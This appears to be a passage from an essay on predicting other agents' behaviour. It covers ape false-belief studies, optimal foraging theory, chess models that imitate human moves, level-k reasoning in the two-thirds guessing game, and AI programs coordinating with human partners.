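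False beliefs seemed to offer a better test, because a person who has one will act on something that isn't true. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eyes. In one film, a man watches someone in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. While the man is away, King Kong moves to the other haystack and then leaves the scene. The man comes back and walks towards a point between the haystacks. Of the 30 apes that then looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man had last seen King Kong. If the apes had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 10 percent of the time.

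The result was clearer in a second film, in which King Kong hid a stolen stone under one of two boxes. Of 22 apes, 17 looked first at the box where the man wrongly believed the stone was. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time. In both films, what had been hidden was gone by the time the man came back, so the apes weren't just looking at where it really was.

Cecilia Heyes, another psychologist, suggested that the movements and colours in the films might have drawn the apes' eyes to the right place. In a 2017 follow-up, Krupenye and colleagues replaced the actors with moving shapes, and the effect disappeared. But this didn't answer Povinelli's objection, because the apes could have predicted where the actors would search without any notion of belief, by using a rule that people look for things where they last saw them, or even where they were last facing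 them.

Researchers had already proposed a way to test this, known as the goggles test. The animal learns from its own experience whether it can see through a new object, then has to predict what someone else using it will do. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) built this into a false-belief film in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*. Some apes became familiar with an opaque barrier, and others with a see-through one that looked identical from a distance. All of them then watched the same film, in which a man hid behind the barrier while someone moved an object and then took the object away. Only the apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque expected him to search in the object's original location.

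This is the best evidence that apes use a model of minds to predict people. Every ape saw the same film, so a rule about what the man visibly did couldn't explain why their predictions differed. The apes also applied what they had learned to a new situation, since they had never seen anyone else use the barrier. They could still have used a rule that people don't respond to events behind things the ape can't see through. But to use this rule, an ape would have to work out from its own experience what affects someone else, which is a large part of understanding that others see. Using its own experience this way would also be a form of mental simulation, so it may depend on apes and people having similar eyes.

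The few replications so far are encouraging. The 2019 experiment reproduced the basic effect, though with several of the same researchers. In 2020 a different team, Hayashi and colleagues, reported a similar pattern of looking in macaques. But eye-tracking tests of this kind have a poor record with people. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind Real?* (Kulke and colleagues, 2018) could not reproduce most of the results it re-tested. Where an ape looks first is also a much weaker sign of what it expects than something it does to get food.

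More recently, Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three male bonobos at a research centre in Iowa. A bonobo watched someone hide a treat under one of three cups. Its human partner, sitting opposite, either saw this too or had their view blocked by a barrier. The partner then asked where the treat was and waited ten seconds before reaching for a cup. If the partner found the treat, the bonobo got to eat it. The bonobos pointed to the right cup about 1.5 seconds sooner, and in roughly 20 percent more trials, when the partner hadn't seen where the treat was hidden.

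The bonobos acted as if they knew when a person was ignorant, and they changed what that person did next. Doing this requires only the shortcut that the middle observer used in Quillien and Taylor-Davies's model, and is less demanding than predicting what someone with a false belief will do.

Povinelli's objection still applies, because a bonobo could do equally well by learning to point whenever there had been a barrier in front of its partner. All three bonobos had spent years around people and had many chances to learn when pointing works. The experiment didn't test them in an unfamiliar situation. Using a barrier that looks solid but that the bonobo knows is see-through would help settle this. A bonobo that followed the rule would point as usual, while one that understood what its partner could see would have less reason to point.

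## Predicting animals from an assumed goal

Biologists are outside predictors when they forecast what an animal will do. They can't learn much by imagining what they would do if they were starlings, and nobody has a working model of a starling's brain. Since the 1960s, they have often used optimal foraging theory instead, which assumes that an animal feeds in whatever way brings in the most energy per second. They then calculate which choices would achieve that.

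This is a partial value model, because animals also have to avoid predators, find mates and raise young. Biologists get the goal from the theory of evolution, not from the animal's choices, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved can't determine it without further assumptions. Animals that fed efficiently tended to leave more offspring, so their descendants should feed efficiently too. Dennett's visitor to a distant planet reasoned in much the same way, but biologists can check their forecasts.

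### When to leave a bush

Suppose a bird eats seeds from bushes that hold 60 seeds each. The seeds get harder to find as the bird eats them, and after t seconds in a bush it has found

60 × t / (t + 5)

It therefore finds half of them in the first five seconds. The next bush is T seconds away. A bird that leaves too early spends most of its day flying, and one that leaves too late spends it looking for the last few seeds. Its average rate is the number of seeds it gets from each bush, divided by the time for the visit and the journey:

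average rate = 60t / ((t + 5)(t + T))

Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, published in 1976, gives the best time to leave. The bird should go when the rate at which it is finding seeds at that moment drops to its average rate for the whole habitat, journeys included. Until then, staying raises the average, and afterwards it lowers it. In this example, the rate at any moment is 300 / (t + 5)², so the bird should leave when

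300 / (t + 5)² = 60t / ((t + 5)(t + T))

This simplifies to 5(t + T) = t(t + 5), and then t² = 5T. The best stay is therefore the square root of 5T, which is 10 seconds if the next bush is 20 seconds away and 20 seconds if it is 80 seconds away, so a journey four times as long only doubles the stay. The number of seeds cancels out, so the answer would be the same if every bush held 600 seeds.

| Length of stay | Seeds found | Seeds per second, 20-second journey | Seeds per second, 80-second journey |
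|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 30 | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| 10 seconds | 40 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 20 seconds | 48 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| 40 seconds | 53 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

A bird that misjudges how long to stay loses fairly little food. With the shorter journey, a bird that stays half or twice as long as it should loses 10 percent of its food, and one that stays 12 seconds instead of 10 loses less than 1 percent. Natural selection would therefore do little to make the bird's timing exact. A predictor should be more confident that the bird will stay longer when the bushes are further apart than that it will stay for exactly 10 seconds.

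### Right about the direction, wrong about the size

Richard Cowie ran one of the first tests of the marginal value theorem in 1977, with great tits, a common European songbird. He gave them several equally good patches of food in an aviary and varied the travel time between them. Nonacs (2001) reports in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* that the birds' stays in a patch varied a lot and were more often too long than too short, compared with the theorem's predictions.

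Later tests produced the same pattern. Nonacs collected 26 studies that could show whether animals stayed too long or left too early. The animals matched the predicted times in only three studies. They mostly stayed too long in 19, mostly left too early in two, and did both about equally in the other two. If animals were equally likely to err either way, a split of at least 19 to 2 in favour of overstaying would happen about once in 9,000 tries. That figure treats the studies as independent, although several used the same species, but chance is still a poor explanation.

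The size of the error also varied. Bluegill sunfish stayed 4 to 157 percent too long on average, depending on the conditions. In one experiment, 11 of 12 starlings matched the theorem's prediction.

The theorem does better at predicting the direction of an effect. Nonacs reports good support for predictions such as animals preferring richer patches and staying longer in them. But this is an easier test, and common sense might do just as well. Someone who has never heard of Charnov's theorem could guess that a bird will stay longer in a bush if the next one is far away, since people tend to buy more per trip when the supermarket is far away.

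The theorem sometimes gets even the direction of an effect wrong. Tree sparrows spent about the same time in patches of five different qualities. In another experiment, starlings stayed longer if their last journey had been long. The theorem predicts no such effect, because one slow trip doesn't change the average for the habitat. The starlings were apparently using the last trip to estimate how far apart the patches were, which would be sensible where travel times change.

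Predicting whether an animal will stay longer or leave sooner can also require details about the food. Suppose all the bushes in a region become worse. If each holds half as many seeds and the bird still finds half of them in five seconds, it should stay as long as before. If the seeds are better hidden and finding half takes 10 seconds, the best stay with a 20-second journey rises from 10 to about 14 seconds. Thums (2013) tracked wild southern elephant seals and estimated how well they were feeding from changes in their body fat. The seals dived for longer where the feeding was relatively poor, which is consistent with the theorem. But someone who knew only that the food was worse couldn't have been sure of this beforehand.

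### What to eat and what to leave

A second branch of the theory predicts which foods an animal will accept. Suppose a large worm gives a bird 10 units of energy and takes 5 seconds to eat, while a small one gives 3 units and takes 3 seconds. The bird should always eat the large worms. If finding one takes S seconds on average, eating only large worms brings in 10 / (S + 5) units per second. Eating a small worm brings in 1 unit per second. The bird should therefore ignore small worms if finding a large one takes less than 5 seconds on average, and eat both kinds if it takes longer.

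The number of small worms makes no difference to this rule. A bird that finds large worms quickly should ignore the small ones even if they are very common. The switch should also be sudden, with the bird taking every small worm on one side of the threshold and none on the other.

Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the great tit (Parus major)*, tested this by offering five captive birds profitable and unprofitable pieces of mealworm on a moving belt. The birds took both kinds when food was scarce and became choosier when it was plentiful. Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, repeated the test with the prey in random order, so the birds couldn't tell what was coming next. The birds took the better prey 95 percent of the time, but they never completely gave up the poorer prey. In 77 percent of cases, they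 ate it about as often as a bird that took everything would.

The theory's accuracy seems to depend a great deal on whether the prey can move. Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed tests of the theory in 2001 and found that it predicted diets less well when the prey was mobile. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence* describes their two explanations. The first is that researchers often leave out the chase and time only how long a predator takes to deal with prey it has caught. If the large worm were a fish that took 15 seconds to catch, it would bring in 10 units in 20 seconds, or half a unit per second. A small fish that needed no chasing would be a better choice, so a prediction that left out the chase would rank the two in the wrong order.

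The other explanation is that a predator's diet may depend more on what it can catch than on what it chooses. If it attacks fast and slow fish equally often, but catches half of the slow ones and a tenth of the fast ones, it will eat five times as many slow fish. An observer who looked only at its stomach contents would wrongly conclude that it prefers slow fish.

Cicada killers are large wasps that stock their nests with paralysed cicadas. *Near-Optimal Foraging in the Pacific Cicada Killer* argues that the theory should work for these wasps because cicadas, although they can fly, rely on hiding instead of fleeing and so are in effect immobile prey. In one population, large wasps did take more large cicadas than expected. A related wasp in Arizona never took the two smallest species of cicada, but this is weaker evidence because few of those cicadas were still alive by the time it was hunting.

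The assumed goal could still be right despite the failures with mobile prey. A predator may be getting as much energy as it can, and the forecast may fail because the biologist doesn't know how hard each animal is to catch.

### When the cue no longer serves the goal

Other failures are harder to fix with more careful measurement, because the animal isn't pursuing the goal directly. It responds to a cue, something it can sense that usually accompanied food, a mate or a safe nest while its species was evolving. A predictor that assumes the animal is pursuing the goal will usually be right as long as the cue and the goal occur together.

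Biologists can test whether an animal is pursuing a goal or responding to a cue by exaggerating the cue. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get fed. Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands, although it looked very little like a gull. He called such an object a supernormal stimulus because it produces a stronger response than the natural one. Oystercatchers similarly neglect their own eggs to sit on a giant artificial one, even if they can hardly stay on top of it.

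People sometimes create supernormal stimuli by accident. In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny like the large females, but even larger, and had rows of bumps in the glass similar to the small dents in the females' wing cases. A predictor that assumed the males wanted offspring would have expected them to ignore the bottles.

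An ecological trap is a place that animals prefer even though they survive or breed less well there. It usually arises when the environment changes faster than the species can adapt. Mayflies looking for water to lay their eggs in recognise it by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. Dry asphalt reflects light in the same way, so mayflies near a road may lay their eggs on it, and the eggs die.

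Suppose one model assumes that mayflies want to lay their eggs where they will hatch, and another predicts egg-laying from polarised light, whether or not the eggs will hatch. Before the road was built, the two would have made nearly the same forecasts. Only the second predicts that mayflies will lay eggs on the asphalt, which polarises light much as water does. A biologist could have found this difference without the road by putting a shiny plastic sheet near a stream.

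The assumed goal is sometimes a better guide than the behavioural model. An animal that can learn may stop responding to a cue that keeps misleading it, and the assumed goal then becomes a better guide again. For example, a bird that gets no food from a new kind of brightly coloured berry will probably stop trying it. The goal also helps when a predictor doesn't know which cue the animal uses, because the predictor can at least infer from the goal what the cue should be related to.

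People have the same problem with food. Sweetness was once a good sign of ripe fruit, but foods like doughnuts are sweet too. Pyke (2017), who applies foraging theory to human diets and advertising, expects the health problems caused by poor diets to persist. An alien that assumed people eat to stay healthy would often mispredict what they eat. It would do better if it knew which tastes people like, and better still if it also knew that some people are on a diet.

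### Rescuing a model that failed

Whenever a forecast fails, a biologist can add another goal or limitation until the model fits. One of Pierce and Ollason's main complaints in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time* (1987) is that biologists can always find some goal, after the fact, that makes an animal's behaviour look ideal. They compare such repairs to the old earth-centred astronomy. Astronomers added smaller circles to the planets' large ones until they could predict the planets' movements very accurately, even though the planets don't go around the earth.

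Pierce and Ollason give Cowie's study of great tits as one example. The birds stayed in patches longer than his model predicted, so he took into account the difference in energy used for travelling and searching, which he had previously treated as negligible. The new predictions didn't differ significantly from what the birds did. But Cowie hadn't measured this energy use, and Pierce and Ollason think he should have before concluding that the birds were feeding optimally. They also point out that poorer data make it easier for a model to pass this kind of test.

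The bird in the bushes shows how easy such a repair can be. Suppose it stays for 14 seconds when the theorem predicts 10. If flying uses 0.8 of a seed's worth of energy per second more than searching does, the best stay is almost exactly 14 seconds. Nobody has measured the 0.8, which was chosen to make the answer come out right. Another biologist could explain the 14 seconds just as well by saying that the bird is slow to notice when food is running out and always stays 40 percent too long.

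A biologist can still test the two repairs. If the next bush is 40 seconds away, the first predicts a stay of about 28 seconds and the second about 20. The biologist could also measure how much energy the bird uses in flight. An added assumption about energy use or goals is worth keeping if it predicts something the biologist didn't use to choose it. Otherwise it only describes what the bird has already done.

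Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied to the attack in the same issue. They accepted some of its points about foraging studies, but said that most of the argument rested on a misunderstanding of how biologists use these models. In a later exchange with another critic, Nonacs and Dill argued that the approach produces several competing explanations that researchers can test against each other. This is a good answer if researchers run the tests. Pierce and Ollason's demand for independent evidence is reasonable, but it justifies doing better experiments rather than giving up on the theory.

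Nonacs's own explanation for why animals stay too long shows what such a test might look like. He simulated animals that could starve or be eaten, and calculated the best decision for each level of energy reserves. Any patch might hide a predator. The longer an animal had been in a patch without meeting one, the safer the patch probably was, and moving on carried an extra 5 percent chance of death. In these conditions, the best strategy was generally to stay longer than the theorem predicts. Animals that followed the theorem did only 21 percent as well at surviving as those that used the best strategy. When Nonacs made the danger the same everywhere and travel no riskier, they did 98 percent as well.

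He already knew that real animals overstay when he built the model, so the fact that it reproduces this behavior is only weak evidence for it. Of the 19 studies in which animals overstayed, 15 used captive animals, most of which presumably had no predators to fear. These animals might still have behaved as cautiously as they would in the wild, but that is a further assumption.

Another explanation doesn't involve predators. Adler and Kotar (1999) modelled a "blundering" forager that can't time its departure and has the same chance of leaving at every moment. If the environment is good enough, it stays longer on average than an animal with perfect timing, even though its only goal is food.

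An animal's behaviour after a meal could help separate these explanations. In Nonacs's simulations, well-fed animals generally ate more of the food in each patch before moving on. If animals overstay by mistake, there is no particular reason for a recent meal to make them stay longer. In one experiment in his review, blue jays that had been fed beforehand overstayed more than usual. That favours his explanation, but it is only one experiment with one species, and he knew about it before he published the model.

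## Games: fast search against human players

Chess players are trying to win, so an observer doesn't have to guess their goal, and can see the whole board just as they can. A chess program and a human player therefore differ mostly in how they decide and how fast they think. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) chose chess partly because computers had been better at it than any person since about 2005, and partly because people had played over a billion recorded games on a single website. With those records, researchers can calculate a program's move-matching accuracy, the share of game positions in which it names the move the human played.

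### How engines choose a move

Stockfish, a traditional chess engine, searches a tree of its possible moves, the replies to them, the answers to those replies, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each branch in hundredths of a pawn, then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move.

The tree grows quickly. With 30 legal moves at every turn, looking five moves ahead (counting both players' moves) gives 30⁵, or about 24 million sequences. The engine saves time by skipping branches that can't affect its choice. If it already has a safe move and finds that a bishop move would lose the queen to one reply, it doesn't need to examine the other replies.

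AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns by playing against itself, without using human games. It starts with a neural network that moves almost at random. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses these to guide its search, spending more time on promising moves. It then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games, and repeats the process. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program built on the same design.

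Someone who uses an engine's choice to predict a person's move is taking Dennett's intentional stance with a great deal of computing power. They assume that the person wants to win and will find the best way to do it.

### Maia and the engines

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested such forecasts on games from Lichess, a free chess site that rates players by skill. The average rating was 1525, and about one player in ten was above 2000. They made nine test sets of roughly 500,000 positions each, for players rated from the 1100s to the 1900s. They left out the opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves players made with less than 30 seconds left.

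They also built Maia, a program that uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, but they trained it to predict the next move a human made. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one rating range. Maia takes in the current position and each player's last six moves and, without searching, predicts the move to which its network gives the highest probability.

| Predictor | Share of moves matched, players rated 1900 |
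|---|---|
| Stockfish, looking 1 move ahead | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, looking 5 moves ahead | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, looking 15 moves ahead | 41.1% |
| Strongest version of Leela | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% |

Looking 15 moves ahead instead of one takes vastly more computation but improved Stockfish's predictions of human moves by only 2 percentage points. Maia, which doesn't look ahead at all, did almost 12 points better than the deepest Stockfish search.

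These programs differ in more than speed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. A test on Maia itself comes closer to doing so. Adding a small amount of tree search lowered Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 points, and searching further made no difference. This is probably because search favours moves that work, while people often play moves that only look good. If a tempting capture loses a rook four moves later, search will drop it from the forecast, but many players will make it.

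Maia also gained about 3 points from seeing the previous moves. A person who has spent five moves preparing an attack will probably continue it, even if a better move has come up. In principle, a perfect player barely needs the previous moves, because the best move depends almost entirely on the current position.

### Predicting weak players with a strong engine

Chess sites create easier computer opponents by limiting how far ahead the engine looks. Such an engine can lose about as often as a beginner does, but it doesn't make the moves a beginner would. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the version of Stockfish that looked furthest ahead predicted players' moves better than the other versions did at almost every level, including for players it would beat every time.

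The advantage is small for weaker players. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a single model to replace the nine versions of Maia. It also reports how well Stockfish predicts the moves of three groups of players.

| Players | 3 moves ahead | 9 moves ahead | 15 moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated up to 1600 | 36.2% | 36.0% | 36.9% |
| Rated 1600 to 2000 | 38.3% | 38.8% | 39.8% |
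| Rated over 2000 | 40.7% | 43.3% | 44.6% |

Searching deeper raised the program's rate of matching human moves by less than 1 point for the weakest group of players and by about 4 points for the strongest. Strong players see further ahead and make fewer mistakes, so a program that finds better moves picks the same moves as them more often.

A deep chess engine can predict some of a weak player's moves because many good moves are obvious. Almost everyone recaptures after losing a piece, and so does any engine. A shallow engine's mistakes often occur because the refutation lies just beyond where its search stops. A beginner may instead overlook a bishop on the far side of the board, which even the shallowest search would notice.

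The programs' choices show how different these kinds of weakness are. Stockfish chose the same move when looking 5 and 15 moves ahead in only 47 percent of positions, while the versions of Maia trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 agreed in 65 percent. Limiting the search has the same problem Stich saw in the soft line, because knowing that someone falls short of the ideal doesn't tell us in what way they fall short.

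Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes, even though players don't intend to make them. But all the models predicted less accurately as the human's move got worse. A position usually has many more bad moves than good ones, so predicting that a player will make a mistake is easier than predicting which one.

### Later models on a common test

The figures from 2020 are not comparable with most later ones because researchers have switched to a different test set. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set, which contains 884,049 positions from fast games played in 2022, with roughly equal numbers of games at each skill level. The original Maia scores 51.6 percent on it when the version closest to each player's rating makes the prediction. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested Maia-3 on the same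 positions.

| Model | Tree search | Share of moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | No | 52.0% |
| Allie (2024) | No | 55.7% |
| Allie (2024) | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | No | 57.1% |

Zhang and colleagues built Allie, a chess model that predicts each move from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word in a sentence. Allie also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Its search is designed to resemble human thinking by exploring more possibilities in positions where people usually take longer.

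The search made Allie a much stronger player but barely improved its predictions of what people would do. Against opponents rated about 2500, roughly grandmaster level, it performed like a player rated 2136 without search and 2528 with it. Its overall prediction accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points, with most of the gain among players rated 2300 or higher.

It is not clear why search slightly helped Allie but badly hurt Maia. The two models differ in their training data, networks and search methods. Earlier work by Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues suggests that the effect of search depends on how far it can depart from the moves a person would probably consider. They found that search slightly improved forecasts when it had to stay close to a model of human play.

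Maia-3 gets the best result without any search, and it is less than a quarter of Allie's size. Part of its advantage comes from a network designed around the geometry of the board, such as the diagonals bishops move along. Monroe and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games Leela played against itself, and it made Leela over 100 rating points stronger. The same design can predict people better or play chess better, depending on whose moves the network learns to imitate.

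Zhang and colleagues found that doubling the size of their model barely improved its predictions, and concluded that the main limit was the supply of human games. They also tested GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI didn't design for chess. It matched 53.7 percent of human moves, more than Maia did, possibly because its training text included many games.

No model will reach 100 percent accuracy, because the same player may choose different moves in the same position. Nobody has measured the irreducible error, so the completeness of these models is unknown. If a typical position has 20 legal moves, a random guess would be right roughly 5 percent of the time. Maia-3's completeness would then be (57.1 − 5) / (65 − 5), or 87 percent, if the best possible model could match 65 percent of moves, and 69 percent if it could match 80 percent.

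### When search does help

The strongest human players calculate enough that an engine can help predict their moves. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026, preprint) used Stockfish to score the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked most likely in each position. A small additional network was then trained to adjust Maia-3's forecast using those scores. For fast games by players rated over 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 percent.

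The improvement came mainly from the engine. Carlson trained two versions that were identical except that only one received Stockfish's scores. He measured them by how much probability they gave to the moves people made. For players rated over 3000, the version without the scores improved on Maia-3 by about 0.5 percent, and the version with them by about 10 percent. The scores were most useful when the move Maia-3 rated most probable was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

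This method uses a model of human play to propose moves, an engine to check them, and human games to determine how much weight to give the engine's evaluations, rather than letting the engine choose the forecast.

Caution is warranted here because the group rated over 3000 contained only 105 players, and because many of the strongest accounts on Lichess don't belong to people playing unaided. Accounts that the site had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules supplied at least 76 percent of this group's moves before Carlson removed them. Any undetected cheats would make an engine look better at predicting humans than it is.

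A similar experiment with the board game Go makes cheating a less likely explanation. Engine scores improved forecasts of professional players by about 2 percent, including in games from 2014 and 2015, before Go programs overtook the best humans. The scores made practically no difference to forecasts of strong amateurs.

Carlson supplied engine scores only for chess players rated 2800 or higher, and for somewhat weaker players in slower games, so his study doesn't test whether the method would help predict an average player. The Go result and the small effect of depth in Tang and colleagues' figures suggest it wouldn't help much.

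### Predicting one particular player

These models predict what a typical player of a given rating would do. Tang and colleagues found that changing the player's rating but not the position altered Maia-2's prediction in up to 22 percent of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6 percent.

Carlson describes earlier work in which researchers retrained Maia on one player's games at a time, which raised its accuracy for that player by 4 to 5 points. This took at least 5,000 games per player, or more than 800 hours of play at ten minutes a game. With about 1,000 games, the retrained model was often worse than the original.

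Newer methods need much less data because they don't start from scratch with each person. Maia4All first finds known players who resemble the new one, and needs only about 20 games. Carlson's model describes each player's style with 32 numbers, and its predictions start to improve after about 60 moves, or roughly two games. The improvement is small, however. For players rated over 3000, adding their style raised accuracy by only about 0.2 points in fast games. The relative gains were larger for weak players, perhaps because they choose from a wider range of moves.

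Such models can also reproduce a person's habits against new opponents. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, using only their games against people outside the group. Each pair of models then played 10,000 games, which Hanna compared with the 1,609 real games the eight had played against each other.

He modelled the players in two ways. The first mainly improved the forecast of how often each player would win, lose or draw, and the second better predicted which openings would appear. With the second method, the correct assignment of the eight models to the eight players matched the real openings most closely out of 40,320 possible assignments.

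The models had therefore learned something specific to each person that still showed when two models played each other. But neither method fully reproduced the real games, and openings are probably the easiest part of a player's style to reproduce, because players often prepare them at home and use them against many opponents.

### What a model of a beginner represents

A predictor might anticipate a beginner's mistake because it misses the same threat the beginner does, or because it detects the threat and predicts that the beginner will ignore it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of Maia-2 to find out which explanation is closer to the truth.

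Researchers collected over a million positions in which the chess model Maia-2 predicted a blunder when they entered a low rating for the player, and the best move when they entered a high one. They then trained simple classifiers to read 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece was under threat, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96 percent of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating, so Maia-2 still represented the threats when it predicted that a weak player would miss them.

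Next, the researchers retrained only the last layer of the network, which turns that internal activity into a choice of move. For players rated below 1200, the share of positions in which the model chose the best move rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have contained the information needed to find those moves.

Jiao and colleagues chose positions where the rating made a dramatic difference, so the same jump wouldn't appear in ordinary games. They also trained a separate last layer for each kind of threat or pattern, and these layers generally did worse than the original on other kinds of position. The study is about a network, so it doesn't show that beginners notice the threats they fail to deal with.

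Maia-2 shows that a predictor can forecast a mistake without sharing the ignorance behind it. An expert using mental simulation would have to ignore what they can see on the board, which is hard. Maia-2 instead learned from millions of games which facts tend not to affect a weak player's move. With enough examples, an alien could do the same, even if it had never made such mistakes itself.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

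An onlooker at a chess game only has to predict the players. In many other situations, people's choices depend on their predictions of each other, and a fast thinker can mispredict them by carrying that reasoning further than they do.

Economists study this with a guessing game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others all work this out and guess 33, the best guess is 22. Each further step of reasoning multiplies the guess by two-thirds. If everyone is perfectly rational and knows that everyone else is too, the only stable answer is 0.

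Level-k models describe people who stop reasoning after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on. In this game, level-0 guesses average 50, so a level-k player above level 0 guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

The economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game with groups of students and published the results in 1995. In the first round of the sessions that used two-thirds, the average guess was about 36.7, so the winning number was about 24.5.

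| Steps of reasoning | Guess | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 24.5 |

Two steps of reasoning would have come very close to the winning number, and each further step would have made the guess worse. A player who chose 0 would have lost to anyone who guessed between 1 and 48. The arithmetic behind 0 is correct, but it rests on a false belief about the other players, and more computing power can't correct that belief. Nagel's players moved towards 0 as they repeated the game and saw the results, so even a predictor that knew their first guesses would have had to keep learning.

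Level-k reasoning simplifies by having each player assume that everyone else stops exactly one step earlier. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, players expect the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. Suppose a two-step player expects 40 percent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the best guess is 26.7, compared with 22.2 under level-k. Both guesses are within about 2 points of Nagel's winning number, so her average alone isn't enough to tell which model is better.

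### Language models that expect too much of people

Language models often reason further than people do in this game, even though they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) compared four language models from 2024 with people in an earlier experiment. The people were 132 students with no training in game theory and 130 professionals who knew it well.

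| Player | Average guess |
|---|---|
| Students | 35.6 |
| Professionals | 27.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 |

This version of the game has two players, so the lower number always wins. If one player guesses 10 and the other 40, the average is 25 and two-thirds of it is 16.7, which is closer to 10 than to 40. A player who chooses 0 can therefore never lose. About 10 percent of the students and 36 percent of the professionals chose 0, but none of the models ever did. Trencsenyi and colleagues suggest that the models may have been repeating reasoning from the more common version with larger groups.

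Low guesses are good in the two-player game, so these averages don't show that the models played badly by overrating their opponents. The researchers tested prediction more directly by asking GPT-4o to act as a first-year student with no knowledge of game theory. Its average guess rose only from 11.2 to 14, while real students had averaged 35.6. Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer, at 28.9. A forecast based on GPT-4o's guesses would have had the students taking about three steps of reasoning, when they actually took about one.

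In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues reran several classic versions of the game with language models and described the opponents to the models. Most of the models chose lower numbers than people had, but they adjusted to how sophisticated the opponents were supposed to be.

A low guess can be correct. In Nagel's sessions, the average guess was 36.7 and the ideal guess was 24.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average of 22.9 in the two-player game would have missed that ideal by only 1.6, while GPT-4o's 11.2 would have missed it by about 13. A model overestimates people only if it guesses lower than their actual behaviour justifies. All the models that Trencsenyi and colleagues tested now have much stronger successors, which may estimate people better or may just take more steps of reasoning. Similarly, language models tend to expect people to choose more rationally between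 gambles than they do.

### Working with a human partner

In chess, an engine loses little by assuming that its opponent is brilliant, because a weaker opponent only makes the game easier. The same assumption can lead to poor results when the other player is a partner.

Suppose two cooks have to carry dishes around a narrow kitchen, and they collide unless both go the same way round. A program that practises with a copy of itself might settle on clockwise and never collide. If a human partner goes clockwise only 30 percent of the time, the program will succeed 30 percent of the time, but it would succeed 70 percent of the time if it switched to anticlockwise. The program could not work this out from the kitchen alone, because the two directions differ only in how often people choose them.

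Micah Carroll and colleagues studied the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), they found that programs trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. They then built a simple behavioural model from recordings of human players and trained another program to work with that model. This program generally did better with real people than the self-play programs did.

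Programs can also learn to work with people without human data. DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), trained a program with a varied set of artificial partners, including half-trained ones that still played badly. When paired with people, it scored higher than a program trained with a model of human play. A program with clumsy and unpredictable partners can't rely on one fixed routine, so it has to respond to what its partner does. Kunal Jha and colleagues reported in *Cross-environment Cooperation* (2025) that practising with a single partner in a huge variety of kitchens also helped programs work with people they had never met.

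These programs may cooperate well without predicting people accurately. A cook can avoid collisions without a forecast by waiting to see which way the other person turns. That works in a kitchen, where there is time to react, but it wouldn't help someone who must decide before the other person acts.

In the board game Diplomacy, players do have to commit before seeing each other's moves. Seven countries compete for control of Europe, and everyone writes orders in secret that take effect at the same time. Nobody can win without some cooperation, so players have to judge who will keep an alliance and who will break it.

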